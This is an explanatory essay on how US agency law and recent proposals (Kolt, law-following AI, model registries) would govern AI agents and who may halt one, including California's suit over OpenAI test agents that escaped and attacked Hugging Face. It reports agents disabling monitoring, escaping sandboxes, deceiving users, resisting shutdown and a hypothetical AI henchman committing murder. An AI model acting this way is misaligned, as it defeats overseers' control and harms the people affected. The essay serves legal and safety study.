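# How legal scholars would govern AI agents, and who could stop one: agency law, law-following design and registration

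## Why is it unclear in law who may stop an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. An early commercial example was Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025. It could order groceries or book a flight for a user by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser, much as a person would. *Governing AI Agents*, by the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026), considers a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The agent might find that the quickest way to do this is to take payment for goods it does not have.

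Several parties now have a reason to want the agent stopped. The user set the goal and has money at stake. The deployer put the agent into service, the developer built the model underneath it (one company may do both), and the platform hosts the sales. The state has an interest in protecting the buyers who were cheated. US law has not settled which of them may halt the agent, meaning suspend it or shut it down, in large part because judges developed their clearest rule on stopping agents in cases where the agents were persons.

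### Ability, authority and duty

Whether someone can halt an agent is a technical matter. The user may have a stop button, and the deployer can close the user's account. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can refuse to serve it, but one that has published the model for download can't stop others from running their copies. The platform can block the agent from its site, which ends the fraud there but not on other sites. Governments can rarely stop an agent themselves and must order someone else to do it.

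In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues describe control over a working agent as split among the company that trains the model, the one that hosts it, the one that builds the agent around it and the user who writes the prompt. The user cannot see or change most of what determines the agent's behavior, and has no contract with most of the companies that can.

Legal authority to halt an agent is the right to do so without wronging anyone, which is separate from having the means. A deployer that cuts off a paying customer mid-task may be breaking its contract, unless the contract allows it. A platform can usually rely on its terms of service, while a public official needs a statute or a court order. A party with both the means and the right may still have no duty to act. The platform in the example might be free to let the fraud continue, or it might owe the buyers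 a duty to act, depending on negligence law and any applicable consumer statutes.

Someone who can shut down an AI agent but lacks the legal authority to do so risks a lawsuit. Having the authority but not the ability may be worse, since a user can forbid the agent to make another sale and still have no way to enforce the ban.

### Stopping a human agent

The law is much clearer about human agents. Agency law is common law, which judges have built up case by case, and it covers relationships in which one party acts for another and under the other's control. US lawyers usually start from its standard summary, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). Judges rely heavily on Restatements, although a Restatement is not a statute and binds only courts that have adopted it.

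Section 1.01 defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, in which the agent owes the principal loyalty. It arises when one person, the principal, shows assent to another person, the agent, acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Control is often missing. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* gives the example of *Batzel v. Smith*, a US case about an email that accused the plaintiff of owning looted paintings. The plaintiff sued the operator of the website that had published the email and the site's commercial sponsor. The sponsor had paid $8,000 and may well have hoped to gain, but the sponsorship agreement gave it no right to control what the operator published, so the judges found no agency.

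A principal's control over an agent includes the power to stop it. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to do the act in question. Section 3.06 of the Restatement lists the events that end this authority, among them death, an agreement between the two parties, a change of circumstances and revocation. Under section 3.10, the principal can revoke the authority by telling the agent, whatever the two had agreed beforehand, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. A principal who promised to keep an agent on for a year may owe damages for breaking the promise, but the authority still ends. A narrow exception covers powers that one party gives another as security, for instance to guarantee a debt.

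An agent may keep apparent authority after the principal revokes its actual authority. Under section 3.11, apparent authority lasts as long as an outsider can reasonably believe, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent still acts for the principal. A supplier who has taken orders from the same purchasing manager for years, and has not heard that the manager was dismissed, may be able to hold the company to one more order. The principal therefore has to tell both the agent and the people the agent deals with that the authority has ended.

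The rule also depends on the agent stopping when the principal says so. Section 8.09 requires agents to follow their principal's lawful instructions, and an agent who carries on regardless is in breach. The rule can't physically stop an agent, but it works because most people stop when they face dismissal and perhaps a lawsuit.

Economists use the same terms more broadly, to describe the costs that arise when someone who acts for you has other goals or knows more than you do. They call this a principal-agent problem, and Michael Jensen and William Meckling's classic 1976 paper on it is about how firms work. To illustrate the difference from the legal notion, Kolt notes that the Restatement's drafters denied that a company's shareholders and directors have a true agency relationship, although economists analyse firms in just those terms. An AI agent fits the economists' notion easily, because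 that notion doesn't require consent or legal status. But the notion describes a problem without specifying a remedy, so it gives no one the power to revoke an agent's authority.

### Why a computer program is not an agent in law

An AI agent does not meet the legal definition of an agent because it is not a person. The Restatement states in comment e to section 1.04 that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and adds: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them."

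DeMott, who was in charge of drafting the Restatement as its Reporter, has explained the reasoning. Almost anyone can act as an agent, including a minor who could not make the same contract on his or her own behalf. But an agent must be able to hold rights and owe obligations, as human beings, corporations and government bodies can. A program cannot, so it counts as a tool, like a typewriter, calculator or fax machine. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and a federal statute on electronic signatures are consistent with the common law on this point. Both use the term "electronic agent" but exclude such agents from their definitions of a person.

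A good practical argument for this view is that it denies users an excuse that employers sometimes have. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee was on a "frolic", a venture of the employee's own. If a program is treated like the typewriter in DeMott's comparison, its user has no such excuse. When the program misbehaves in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the user is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty machine. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that agency law should keep people who act through others from escaping the consequences of that choice, and treating the program as a tool serves the same purpose.

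On the tool view, a user can stop using a tool in their own hands without revoking any authority, as a typist does with a typewriter. But many AI agents run on someone else's machines, under settings someone else chose. If such an agent is a tool, several parties control it at once, and the comment gives no guidance on which of them may stop it.

Scholars disagree about whether the comment is right, and Kolt collects both sides. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who wrote the most comprehensive book on the subject (2011), challenge it. Matthew Scherer (2018) also does, arguing that agency law already expects agents to have intelligence and discretion, and sometimes to act directly against their instructions, so unpredictability is no reason to exclude software. Anthony Bellia (2001) takes the other side, arguing that giving a bot actual authority creates a relationship that no lawyer would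 recognise as one of principal and agent. Shawn Bayern (2021) adds that agency law "needlessly complicates" the response when an algorithm does something unexpected. Kolt reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents at common law, but notes that the drafters cited a single article in support of their comment and none of the earlier work against it.

One possible compromise is a sliding scale, with the case for applying agency law growing stronger as software becomes more autonomous. Simon Chesterman (2021) objects that a principal is not responsible for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, so agency law would not hold users responsible for AI systems that have escaped their control, which will be the hardest cases.

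Kolt takes the words "at present" to suggest that technological advances could lead to a different rule. But DeMott reasons that programs fall outside agency law because they cannot hold rights or owe obligations. On that reasoning, a more capable program would also fall outside it until a court or legislature changed its legal status. This seems the better reading, since the definition in section 1.01 requires both parties to be persons and does not mention skill.

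Even a program that qualified as an agent would need a principal, and Cheong and colleagues consider the principal's identity indeterminate when so many parties shape what the agent does. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of recent scholarship, Christina Lee of the University of San Diego calls developers "shadow principals" because they have a lasting but hidden influence over the agent, and agency law has no category for them. The power to revoke an agent's authority belongs to the principal. If the user is the only principal, the developer's authority to stop the agent must come from elsewhere, most likely a contract.

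Congress could settle part of this by statute. Senator Mark Warner's 2026 AI AGENT Act, a bill, would require consumer-facing agents to operate under documented, limited and revocable authorisation from the user. Users would then have a right to withdraw permission whether or not the program is an agent at common law. The provision would not by itself give that right to the developer, or to the buyer who paid for goods that never arrived.

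### Liability, personhood, registration and licensing

Even if nobody has a clear right to halt an agent, somebody may still do it to avoid paying for the harm. Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong. In its most familiar form, set out in section 7.07 of the Restatement, an employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs such as fraud or careless injury) that an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. *Law-Following AI* (O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) notes a problem with extending this rule to software. The employee must have committed a tort, so a court would first need some way to find that the program's own behaviour was tortious.

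Negligence avoids this problem because it concerns the defendant's own conduct. A person is negligent if he or she owes someone reasonable care, fails to take it and so harms them. Negligence is also the most likely general source of a duty to stop an agent. A claim would be easy to bring against a user who watches the agent cheat buyers, has a stop button and does not use it. It is much harder to say what reasonable care would require of a developer who finds the same fraud in a log file. Agency law has a milder rule in section 2.05, under which a person who knows that others mistakenly believe someone is his or her agent, and that they may act on that belief, risks liability for not taking reasonable steps to warn them. That rule gives the person a reason to warn others but does not create a duty to shut the agent down.

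A legal person is usually defined as an entity to which the law gives both rights and duties. It need not be human. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) lists corporations, ships and municipalities among existing legal persons, and on the theory that most lawyers hold, almost anything could become one. *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (Lawrence Solum, 1992) opened the debate about machines. Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing property for someone else's benefit, and whether it could invoke the individual rights in the US Constitution. He called the question "only theoretical" at the time because no existing program had abilities that would justify a serious inquiry by a court.

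Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed statutes that rule out legal personhood for AI, animals and the natural environment. If DeMott is right that only a person can be an agent, agency law's rule on revocation cannot apply directly to AI in those states. But personhood could also make an AI harder to stop, since an AI with rights of its own might claim a right not to be shut down.

Registration and licensing apply before any harm occurs. Registration, like that of companies, requires giving a government basic information about a model before anyone may lawfully use it. Licensing, like that of lawyers and hospitals, requires permission, which the government grants only to applicants who meet substantive requirements.

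### Three proposals

Three proposals address different parts of this problem, though none is chiefly about shutdown. Kolt's 2026 article uses economics and agency law to analyse the relationship between people and the agents they delegate to. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) want developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders. They reserve the term "AI agent" for a system as competent as a human expert at any task done on a computer, which is narrower than the usual sense. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) would inform governments by obliging developers to register their largest models. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar a former justice of the California Supreme Court, while Tim O'Reilly is a publisher, not a lawyer. Their proposal covers models, not agents, so any power it implies over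 an agent would have to be exercised through the underlying model.

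## What does the law of principal and agent offer, and where does it fail?

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents*, circulated in January 2025 and published in the *Notre Dame Law Review* in 2026, reports a consensus that AI agents are not agents at common law. Kolt still thinks agency law is useful for understanding them. He borrows its vocabulary and principles without asking how a court would apply it to software, and he leaves legal personhood aside. He draws on economics to explain why delegation goes wrong, and on the common law for centuries of attempts to deal with it. This kind of analogy can suggest who should have the power to halt an AI agent, but it can't give anyone that power.

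### One instruction, four problems

Kolt's retail example, in which a user tells an agent to make $1 million, comes from a task that the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed in 2023 as a new kind of Turing test. The instruction doesn't specify the platform, the goods, the customers or how the agent may advertise, so the agent has to decide these things itself. Kolt treats this as a problem of authority. Human agents face it daily, and comment f to section 2.02 of the Restatement requires them to infer "in a reasonable manner" what the principal wants. Sometimes they must ask. A human shop manager would know without being told not to take payment for goods that don't exist.

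An AI agent may not draw that inference. Kolt cites Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who observes that people often leave something they care about out of an objective, and an AI system will then often push it to an extreme. In the retail example, fair dealing is harder to measure than profit. Kolt regards the alignment problem, the difficulty of building AI systems that reliably pursue what people want, as a principal-agent problem in a new setting. As a partial remedy, he mentions training agents to be uncertain about their users' goals, so that they ask more often. Answering takes the user's time, and an agent that asks about every listing isn't much help.

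The agent will also have information that its user lacks, which economists call information asymmetry. Before handing over the money, the user can't easily tell whether an agent that books flights well can also run a shop. Afterwards, the user may see that the agent made a profit without learning how, and so have no reason to stop it. Under section 8.11 of the Restatement, a human agent must make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that the principal would want to have. But that duty covers what the agent knows or should know, and scientists haven't settled how to establish what a model "knows" or whether its reports are accurate. Kolt also points to research in which AI systems deceived people and strategically withheld information.

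The duty of loyalty is harder to apply to AI agents. Agency law forbids human agents to take a secret profit from the principal's business, help the other side in a deal, compete with the principal or exploit confidential information. Those rules are designed for agents with interests of their own. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue anything like self-interest. He is more concerned that profit-making companies build them. The retail agent might, for instance, pass the user's sales data to its developer for training new models, which would benefit the developer but not the user.

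Christina Lee's description of developers as "shadow principals" applies most strongly to the duty of loyalty. That duty gives the user little protection if the developer shaped the agent before the user began using it. Agency law usually handles conflicts of interest by requiring the agent to disclose them. For an AI agent, the developer would have to build a product that reports the developer's own conflicts.

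Finally, an AI agent may delegate work to subagents. AutoGPT, an early AI agent, could create them to help with its tasks, and a retail agent might use one to write listings and another to answer customers. A human agent can usually appoint a subagent only if the agent reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when the principal is out of reach. Kolt asks whether AI subagents should report only to the agent that created them or to the human user as well. The answer affects how a user can stop an agent, because preventing further harm may also mean intervening on its subagents, as Alan Chan and colleagues point out in a paper Kolt cites. A user who shuts down the main agent may not know about its subagents, which could keep operating.

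### Incentives, monitoring and penalties

Principals have traditionally controlled agents by rewarding, monitoring and punishing them. Kolt argues that all three methods work badly on AI agents.

Companies pay executives partly in shares so that the executives gain when the owners do. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, whom Kolt quotes, object that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever their programming tells them to. A developer could perhaps build an agent that did care about its own money, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver replies that it would then have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else, which is the problem agency law exists to solve. Financial incentives also wouldn't prevent the many failures that come from incompetence rather than motive, such as when a customer service agent misstates its company's policies because it has met an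 unfamiliar question.

Even human agents are difficult to monitor, since people often hire experts to do work they can't do or judge themselves. AI agents are harder still to monitor because they work faster and at greater scale. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price see something circular in relying on people to check systems that are meant to outperform people. A second AI system could monitor the first instead. Kolt calls this promising but potentially perilous, because the monitor can fail in the same ways as the agent and may lead people to trust the agent too much.

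The nonprofit evaluator METR has told Congress that many leading AI companies already rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That is good evidence for Kolt's worry. Even when a monitor works, somebody still has to act on its alerts.

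Penalties work no better if they fall on the agent itself. Fines and prison sentences deter people because they value money and freedom, and a bad reputation hurts because they care what others think. This may not be true of a program. Kolt, however, notes an argument by Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira that producers of AI systems may be very sensitive to their reputations, and could perhaps train their systems accordingly.

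### Ending the relationship

Kolt comes closest to the question of who may halt an agent in a short passage on termination. Under section 3.09 of the Restatement, a human agent's authority can end without being revoked, when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the agent acting. A shop manager who learns that the only supplier has gone bankrupt should stop taking payments without waiting for the owner to call. A developer could try to build the same rule into an AI agent, so that it would stop even when the user has noticed nothing. But the rule would depend on the agent's own judgement, which may be faulty at that moment.

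Kolt argues that shutting down an AI agent may be too disruptive if it works in a high-stakes setting. Suppose an agent schedules a hospital's operating theatres. The hospital may have the right to switch it off during the working day but not dare to unless someone is ready to take over. Dismissing a human scheduler causes similar trouble, though colleagues can often fill in. A right to halt an agent therefore seems to be of limited use without a fallback, and agency law doesn't require a principal to keep one.

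The agent may also resist being switched off. Kolt relies here on theoretical work, including *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In their model, a machine that is certain of its goal has nothing to gain from letting a person switch it off. A machine that is unsure what the person wants has a reason to allow it if the person is a reasonably good judge, because the decision to switch it off is evidence of what the person wants. So the uncertainty that makes an agent ask more questions might also make it easier to stop.

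Trying to make penalties effective against AI agents could backfire. A developer might design an agent to value its own freedom so that the threat of losing it would deter misconduct, but Kolt warns that such an agent would have an incentive to resist shutdown. The same kinds of fear that deter people from misconduct and make them obey could therefore make an AI agent harder to shut down. Some researchers think a tendency to resist shutdown could appear even if nobody designed it.

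Kolt's article cites two earlier warnings that also bear on halting an agent. In 1960 Norbert Wiener warned about machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene before the action is complete. A right to revoke an agent's authority doesn't help buyers whose money has already gone. Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard worries about agents that keep running after people lose interest in them. He compares them to space junk, since there is no framework for identifying them, finding who set them up, or deciding "how and under what authority to turn them off". Revocation needs a principal who is still monitoring the agent. A human agent's authority ends when the principal dies, but an AI agent on a rented server will probably run until the payments stop.

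### Whose interests, and who can see

Kolt concludes that AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure, which he organises around the principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability.

Kolt uses "inclusivity" to mean that an agent should serve interests beyond those of its user. A retail agent perfectly loyal to its user might still discriminate unfairly on price or buy goods that do great damage to the environment. Existing law deals with some divided loyalties. Co-principals can appoint the same agent, and a trustee may have to deal impartially with several beneficiaries. Kolt doesn't settle whose interests an AI agent should serve.

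Kolt's principle of inclusivity could widen the group of people with a claim to stop an agent, though he doesn't draw that conclusion. If the agent must take account of the buyers, they have some reason to expect a way to halt it when it cheats them, but the user may want to keep it running. One way to resolve such conflicts in agency law is to get every principal's consent, which Kolt considers highly impractical for a system with thousands or millions of principals. Any workable rule would have to let someone halt the agent over the objections of others, and the principle doesn't specify who.

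Visibility is a more practical proposal. Agents can be designed to log everything they do, which no employer can ask of a human. Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes out, although it may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Kolt discusses proposals for activity logs, real-time surveillance, identifiers that show when an agent is involved, and access for outside auditors to a model's code and training data. These measures would help someone decide whether to stop an agent, and later help a court work out who could have stopped it.

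### Liability and the reason to halt

Liability is the part of Kolt's proposal that affects halting most directly, because it can make letting an agent run more expensive than stopping it. He draws on two sections of the Restatement. Section 7.04 makes a principal liable for an agent's tort if the conduct was within the agent's actual authority or the principal ratified it. Section 7.05 makes a principal liable for harm caused by its own negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent".

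Section 7.04 would do little for the cheated buyers. The user never expressly authorised fraud, so a court would have to decide whether an open-ended order to make money included it. Simon Chesterman objects that agency law does not hold principals liable when an agent exceeds its authority, and that objection is strong here. It has much less force against section 7.05, which makes principals liable for their own carelessness even when the agent does so. Chesterman also makes the point that the agency relationship presumes some underlying responsibility in the AI system itself, which is a strange thing to presume of a program.

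Section 7.05 is also limited by comment d, under which conduct is negligent only if harm was foreseeable. Kolt doubts that this requirement suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict. The protection it gives a company will depend on how broadly a court describes the harm. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen that an agent would sell garden furniture it did not have, but it is easy to foresee that an agent instructed only to make money might cheat somebody.

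The analogy fails more seriously over who counts as the principal. One employer usually selects, trains and supervises a human employee, and can dismiss them. With an AI agent, the developer trains it, the user selects it, and the deployer may supervise it, if anyone does. The divided control that Cheong and colleagues describe therefore substantially weakens section 7.05, since each party can blame a step that another took.

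Kolt would ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. He would look at each party's access to information such as safety test results, its ability to change the agent's design or operation, and its technical and financial means. In the retail example, this would probably put more of the burden on the developer and deployer than on a user with $100,000. Kolt gives no rule for cases where one party could prevent the harm and another could pay for it. For example, a small deployer may be able to shut the agent off but have no money, while a rich developer that published its model for download has no control over the copy doing the damage.

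Oliver has a good reason for not simply making liability follow control. He points out that, under ordinary agency principles, the more autonomous an agent is, the less likely its principal is to be liable for its torts. Operators of AI programs could then avoid liability by failing to control them, for example by removing the stop button.

Whether Kolt's test avoids this depends on when a court measures the ability to prevent harm. If the court measures it on the day of the fraud, a company that has given up control can still say that it could do nothing. If the court measures it at the design stage, leaving out a stop button counts against the company. The second reading fits Kolt's wording better, since he refers to ability *ex ante* and includes the power to alter an agent's design.

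A duty to halt an agent can be inferred from the word "retaining" in section 7.05, though Kolt doesn't propose one. An employer who discovers that a delivery driver drinks on the job but keeps the driver on the road risks liability for the next accident. By analogy, a deployer that knows its agent is defrauding buyers and keeps it in service would be negligent. The duty would require reasonable care, so freezing the agent's payments might be enough. It would also have to cover what the deployer should have known, because otherwise deployers would be safest if they didn't monitor their agents.

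This inferred duty has some weaknesses as an incentive. If a company halts an agent, a customer whose work is interrupted is easy to identify and likely to complain of breach of contract. But a thousand buyers who lost $40 each may never sue, and a company that expects them not to will leave the agent running longer than it should.

Under the Restatement, agents with special skills must use them, so courts might hold an AI agent built for one field to a higher standard than a general-purpose one. Kolt fears that the added liability would deter large developers from building specialist agents, leaving the work to smaller companies with less to spend on safety.

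### California's suit against OpenAI

A pending case will test some of these ideas. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which AI agents the company was testing got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights a community shares. Neither theory requires a judge to decide whether a program can be an agent in law or commit a tort.

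Foreseeability is still central. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These allegations resemble negligent supervision under section 7.05, although the state is not relying on agency law.

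They also reverse Oliver's perverse incentive, since California treats the loss of control as part of the wrong and not as an excuse. Bonta told reporters that he rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines", according to Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. Boone reports that an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards. The reply may not help OpenAI much on foreseeability, because a careful lab could expect a problem that every major lab has identified.

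The case is an easier test than the retail example would be. OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and set their tasks, so there is no dispute over which company should have stopped them. A victory for California would do little to clarify the responsibility of a user or deployer who relies on another company's model.

California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, restitution and the surrender of profits. It also wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged unlawful practices and abate the nuisance. Such an order could directly help to stop agents if it made the company suspend some of its tests or keep a reliable means of stopping them. But it would work only on future agents, because the attack lasted about two and a half days and California filed suit four months later.

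News reports up to early December 2026 mention no ruling. Four outside nonprofit groups are trying the same legal route. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI ask the same court for an injunction against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX.

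## Should an agent refuse illegal orders, and would it need legal personhood?

California sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face. O'Keefe and colleagues propose a safeguard that would work before any harm is done, without relying on someone to notice the crime and stop the agent in time. They want developers to build AI agents that obey a broad set of laws, refusing both illegal orders from their principals and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones.

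### Henchmen

O'Keefe and his co-authors call the alternative an AI henchman, an agent that is loyal to its principal and breaks the law whenever this serves the principal. In one of their illustrations, set in 2032, President Palmer is losing a re-election race to Senator Stephens, but polls show her doing much better against his running mate. She secretly orders a team of military cyber agents to kill Stephens, using an AI adviser that can pass her orders down the chain of command. The agents look up his travel plans, hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, killing everyone on board. They imitate the coding style of foreign hackers to hide their involvement.

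A president who gave that order to human officers would need to find enough of them willing to obey. Soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders and risk prosecution if they obey them, but fear of prosecution does not deter an AI henchman.

An agent that obeyed the law only to avoid the consequences of breaking it would still obey it most of the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare such an agent to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop would be worse for him than a late delivery. They also compare it to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only as a guide to what the state may do to him. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the opposite attitude, in which people accept legal rules as a guide to how they should behave. An agent could be built to act as if it had that attitude, whether or not a program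 can have one.

An AI henchman would have some advantages over a human accomplice. It would not testify against its principal for a lighter sentence, and its owner might be able to wipe its memory. It might also hide its crimes from the principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them. O'Keefe and his co-authors expect healthy demand for such agents if they reach the market, since many ordinary people might not mind an agent that broke the law in small ways for them.

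### Which laws, and whose agents?

The proposal does not require agents to obey every law perfectly. It treats the core of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law as far more important than the rule against jaywalking, and it would sometimes let an agent do something that it judges may be illegal. O'Keefe and his co-authors are unsure whether private users should have to use law-following agents. They think the case for requiring them is strongest in government work, where immunity from lawsuits makes liability a weak deterrent.

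They give the example of a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a "person" under the statute, the state is immune, and the medical staff were deceived.

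### Duties without rights

The argument for law-following agents starts from agency law. Under section 8.09 of the Restatement, human agents have to follow only lawful instructions. A promise to commit a crime is unenforceable, and an agent who commits one is liable even if the principal ordered it. O'Keefe and his co-authors infer that agency law has always assumed agents who owe their own duty to obey the law. A program owes no such duty, so an employer who replaces a person with an AI agent also removes a legal limit on how the work is done. O'Keefe and his co-authors would restore that limit by imposing duties directly on the AI agent.

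An AI agent could have a duty to refuse illegal orders without being a legal person, because the law can separate rights from duties. It protects small children, who have few duties, and corpses, which have none. O'Keefe and his co-authors use the term "legal actor" for an entity that has legal duties and whose actions the law treats as its own, even if it has no rights. They think AI agents qualify because the agents can reason about a legal rule and change their behaviour to fit it. Some critics reply that an agent is only a tool. O'Keefe and his co-authors accept that we blame the stabber and not the knife, but say that if a knife could detect a murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) similarly argues that agents acting in the world will either comply with the law or violate it, however the law classifies them.

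The law may not need this new category. Legislatures require manufacturers to fit brakes without imposing duties on cars, and they could likewise require developers to build agents that refuse to commit crimes. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that some scholars at the Cambridge workshop in August 2025 worried that talk of legal actors would draw attention away from developers. O'Keefe and his co-authors answer that developers and principals should have their own duty to ensure that their agents follow the law.

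The category would remove one obstacle to vicarious liability, though. If an agent owed duties of its own, a court could find that it had breached one and then consider whether its principal is liable.

Corporations are the main precedent for building lawfulness into an artificial entity. US states charter them only for lawful purposes, and directors who intentionally make a company break the law breach their duty of good faith. Courts can dissolve a corporation that repeatedly breaks the law, which is the nearest thing in company law to a shutdown, although they regard this as an extreme remedy. But a corporation acts through people, any of whom may refuse an illegal order. It is also a legal person, so it is not an example of an entity that has legal duties but no rights.

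Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, offers closer analogies. Spanish law recognises entities without legal personality, including investment funds and communities of property owners, which can hold separate assets and be sued and fined in their own name. The authorised unit trust, a British investment fund, works similarly. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority must approve one before it opens, and can later suspend it or wind it up. Hernandez Delgado suggests that a regulator could likewise revoke an AI agent's access to computing power. The Spanish example also partly answers a complaint in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) that proposals of this kind rely on the common law and neglect other legal systems.

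### Can a program intend to break the law?

Most crimes require a mental state such as intent or knowledge, and many people doubt that a program can have one. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts can't see into human minds either, so they infer intent from outward signs. For an AI agent, those signs might include its instructions and training. A court could presume that an agent "knows" any fact someone has entered into it. The reasoning that many models write out before acting could also be evidence, much like a person's notes.

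Legislatures could also define offences for AI agents that don't require a mental state. O'Keefe and his co-authors give the example of deceptive business practice, a minor crime that consists of making a false or misleading written statement to obtain property, while knowing that it is false or being reckless about it. An agent that never made such statements would comply with that law, whatever it intended. Taken literally, this standard would be too strict, since an agent that innocently repeated a seller's mistake would break it. They also suggest a better standard, which would judge the agent by whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

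### Who would enforce the duty?

O'Keefe and his co-authors leave open whether the person who develops, possesses, deploys or uses an agent should have to ensure that it follows the law. They discuss several means of enforcement, but few of them would let anyone halt an agent.

The most familiar approach is to impose sanctions after the fact. Courts could treat the use of an AI henchman as negligence, and legislatures could add fines that apply even when nobody is hurt. Congress could also let victims sue the federal government over its AI agents. These measures give an agent's operator a reason to switch it off, but they don't give anyone else the power to do so.

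For high-stakes government work, O'Keefe and his co-authors want a government agency to need permission before it deploys an AI agent, and the agent to reach a minimum score on a test of law-following before permission is given. Whoever grants permission could therefore prevent an agent from starting. To halt one already at work, they would also need the power to withdraw permission, which the proposal does not spell out. The proposal's lighter option for private developers is a duty to disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow and how reliably the agents follow them.

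Nullification rules would cancel the legal effect of what an AI henchman does. A person tricked by one into a bad contract could get out of the contract, and Congress could void any official act by an agent that had not been shown to follow the law. That could stop an unlawful regulation, but it would not have prevented the senator's bus from going off the bridge.

Denying an agent computing infrastructure comes closest to a power to stop it. Manufacturers might design AI chips that run only agents certified as law-following, much as the iPhone's hardware lets Apple control which apps people install. If the chips kept checking an agent's certificate, the certifying body could stop the agent by withdrawing its certificate. This would not work on chips that lack this check.

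Law-following agents might also be easier to halt, though O'Keefe and his co-authors don't argue this. If a court could directly order an agent to stop, following the law would include obeying that order, even if the agent's user wanted it to continue. The cheated buyers in Kolt's retail example need a way to stop an agent against its user's wishes.

### What would personhood change?

An AI agent with rights might contest such an order by asking a court to protect its property or other interests. An agent with only duties could not. Its owner might still object, but only on the owner's own behalf.

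Even an agent with only duties might need some rights in practice. According to Lawfare, some workshop participants argued that a court can't fairly decide whether an AI broke the law unless the AI has procedural rights, such as a right to counsel and to appeal. The report accepts this but suggests that an AI could manage with many fewer rights than most legal persons have. An appeal could delay a shutdown for months. Legislatures could avoid this by letting officials halt the agent before the appeal is heard, just as health inspectors can often close a restaurant before its owner appeals.

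Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein would give AI systems much more, including secure property rights. They argue that these rights would let people and AI systems with conflicting goals benefit from repeated trade, giving both less reason to fight. The workshop report treats this as a possible alternative if law-following AI does not arrive in time. The argument is strongest for systems that people can no longer reliably control. If an operator can still switch an agent off, giving it rights would make that legally harder, and the operator may not yet need the cooperation gained in return.

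Several US states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. Besides Idaho and Utah, North Dakota passed a statute against it in 2023, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The Regulatory Review listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June 2026, but *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts it as passed.

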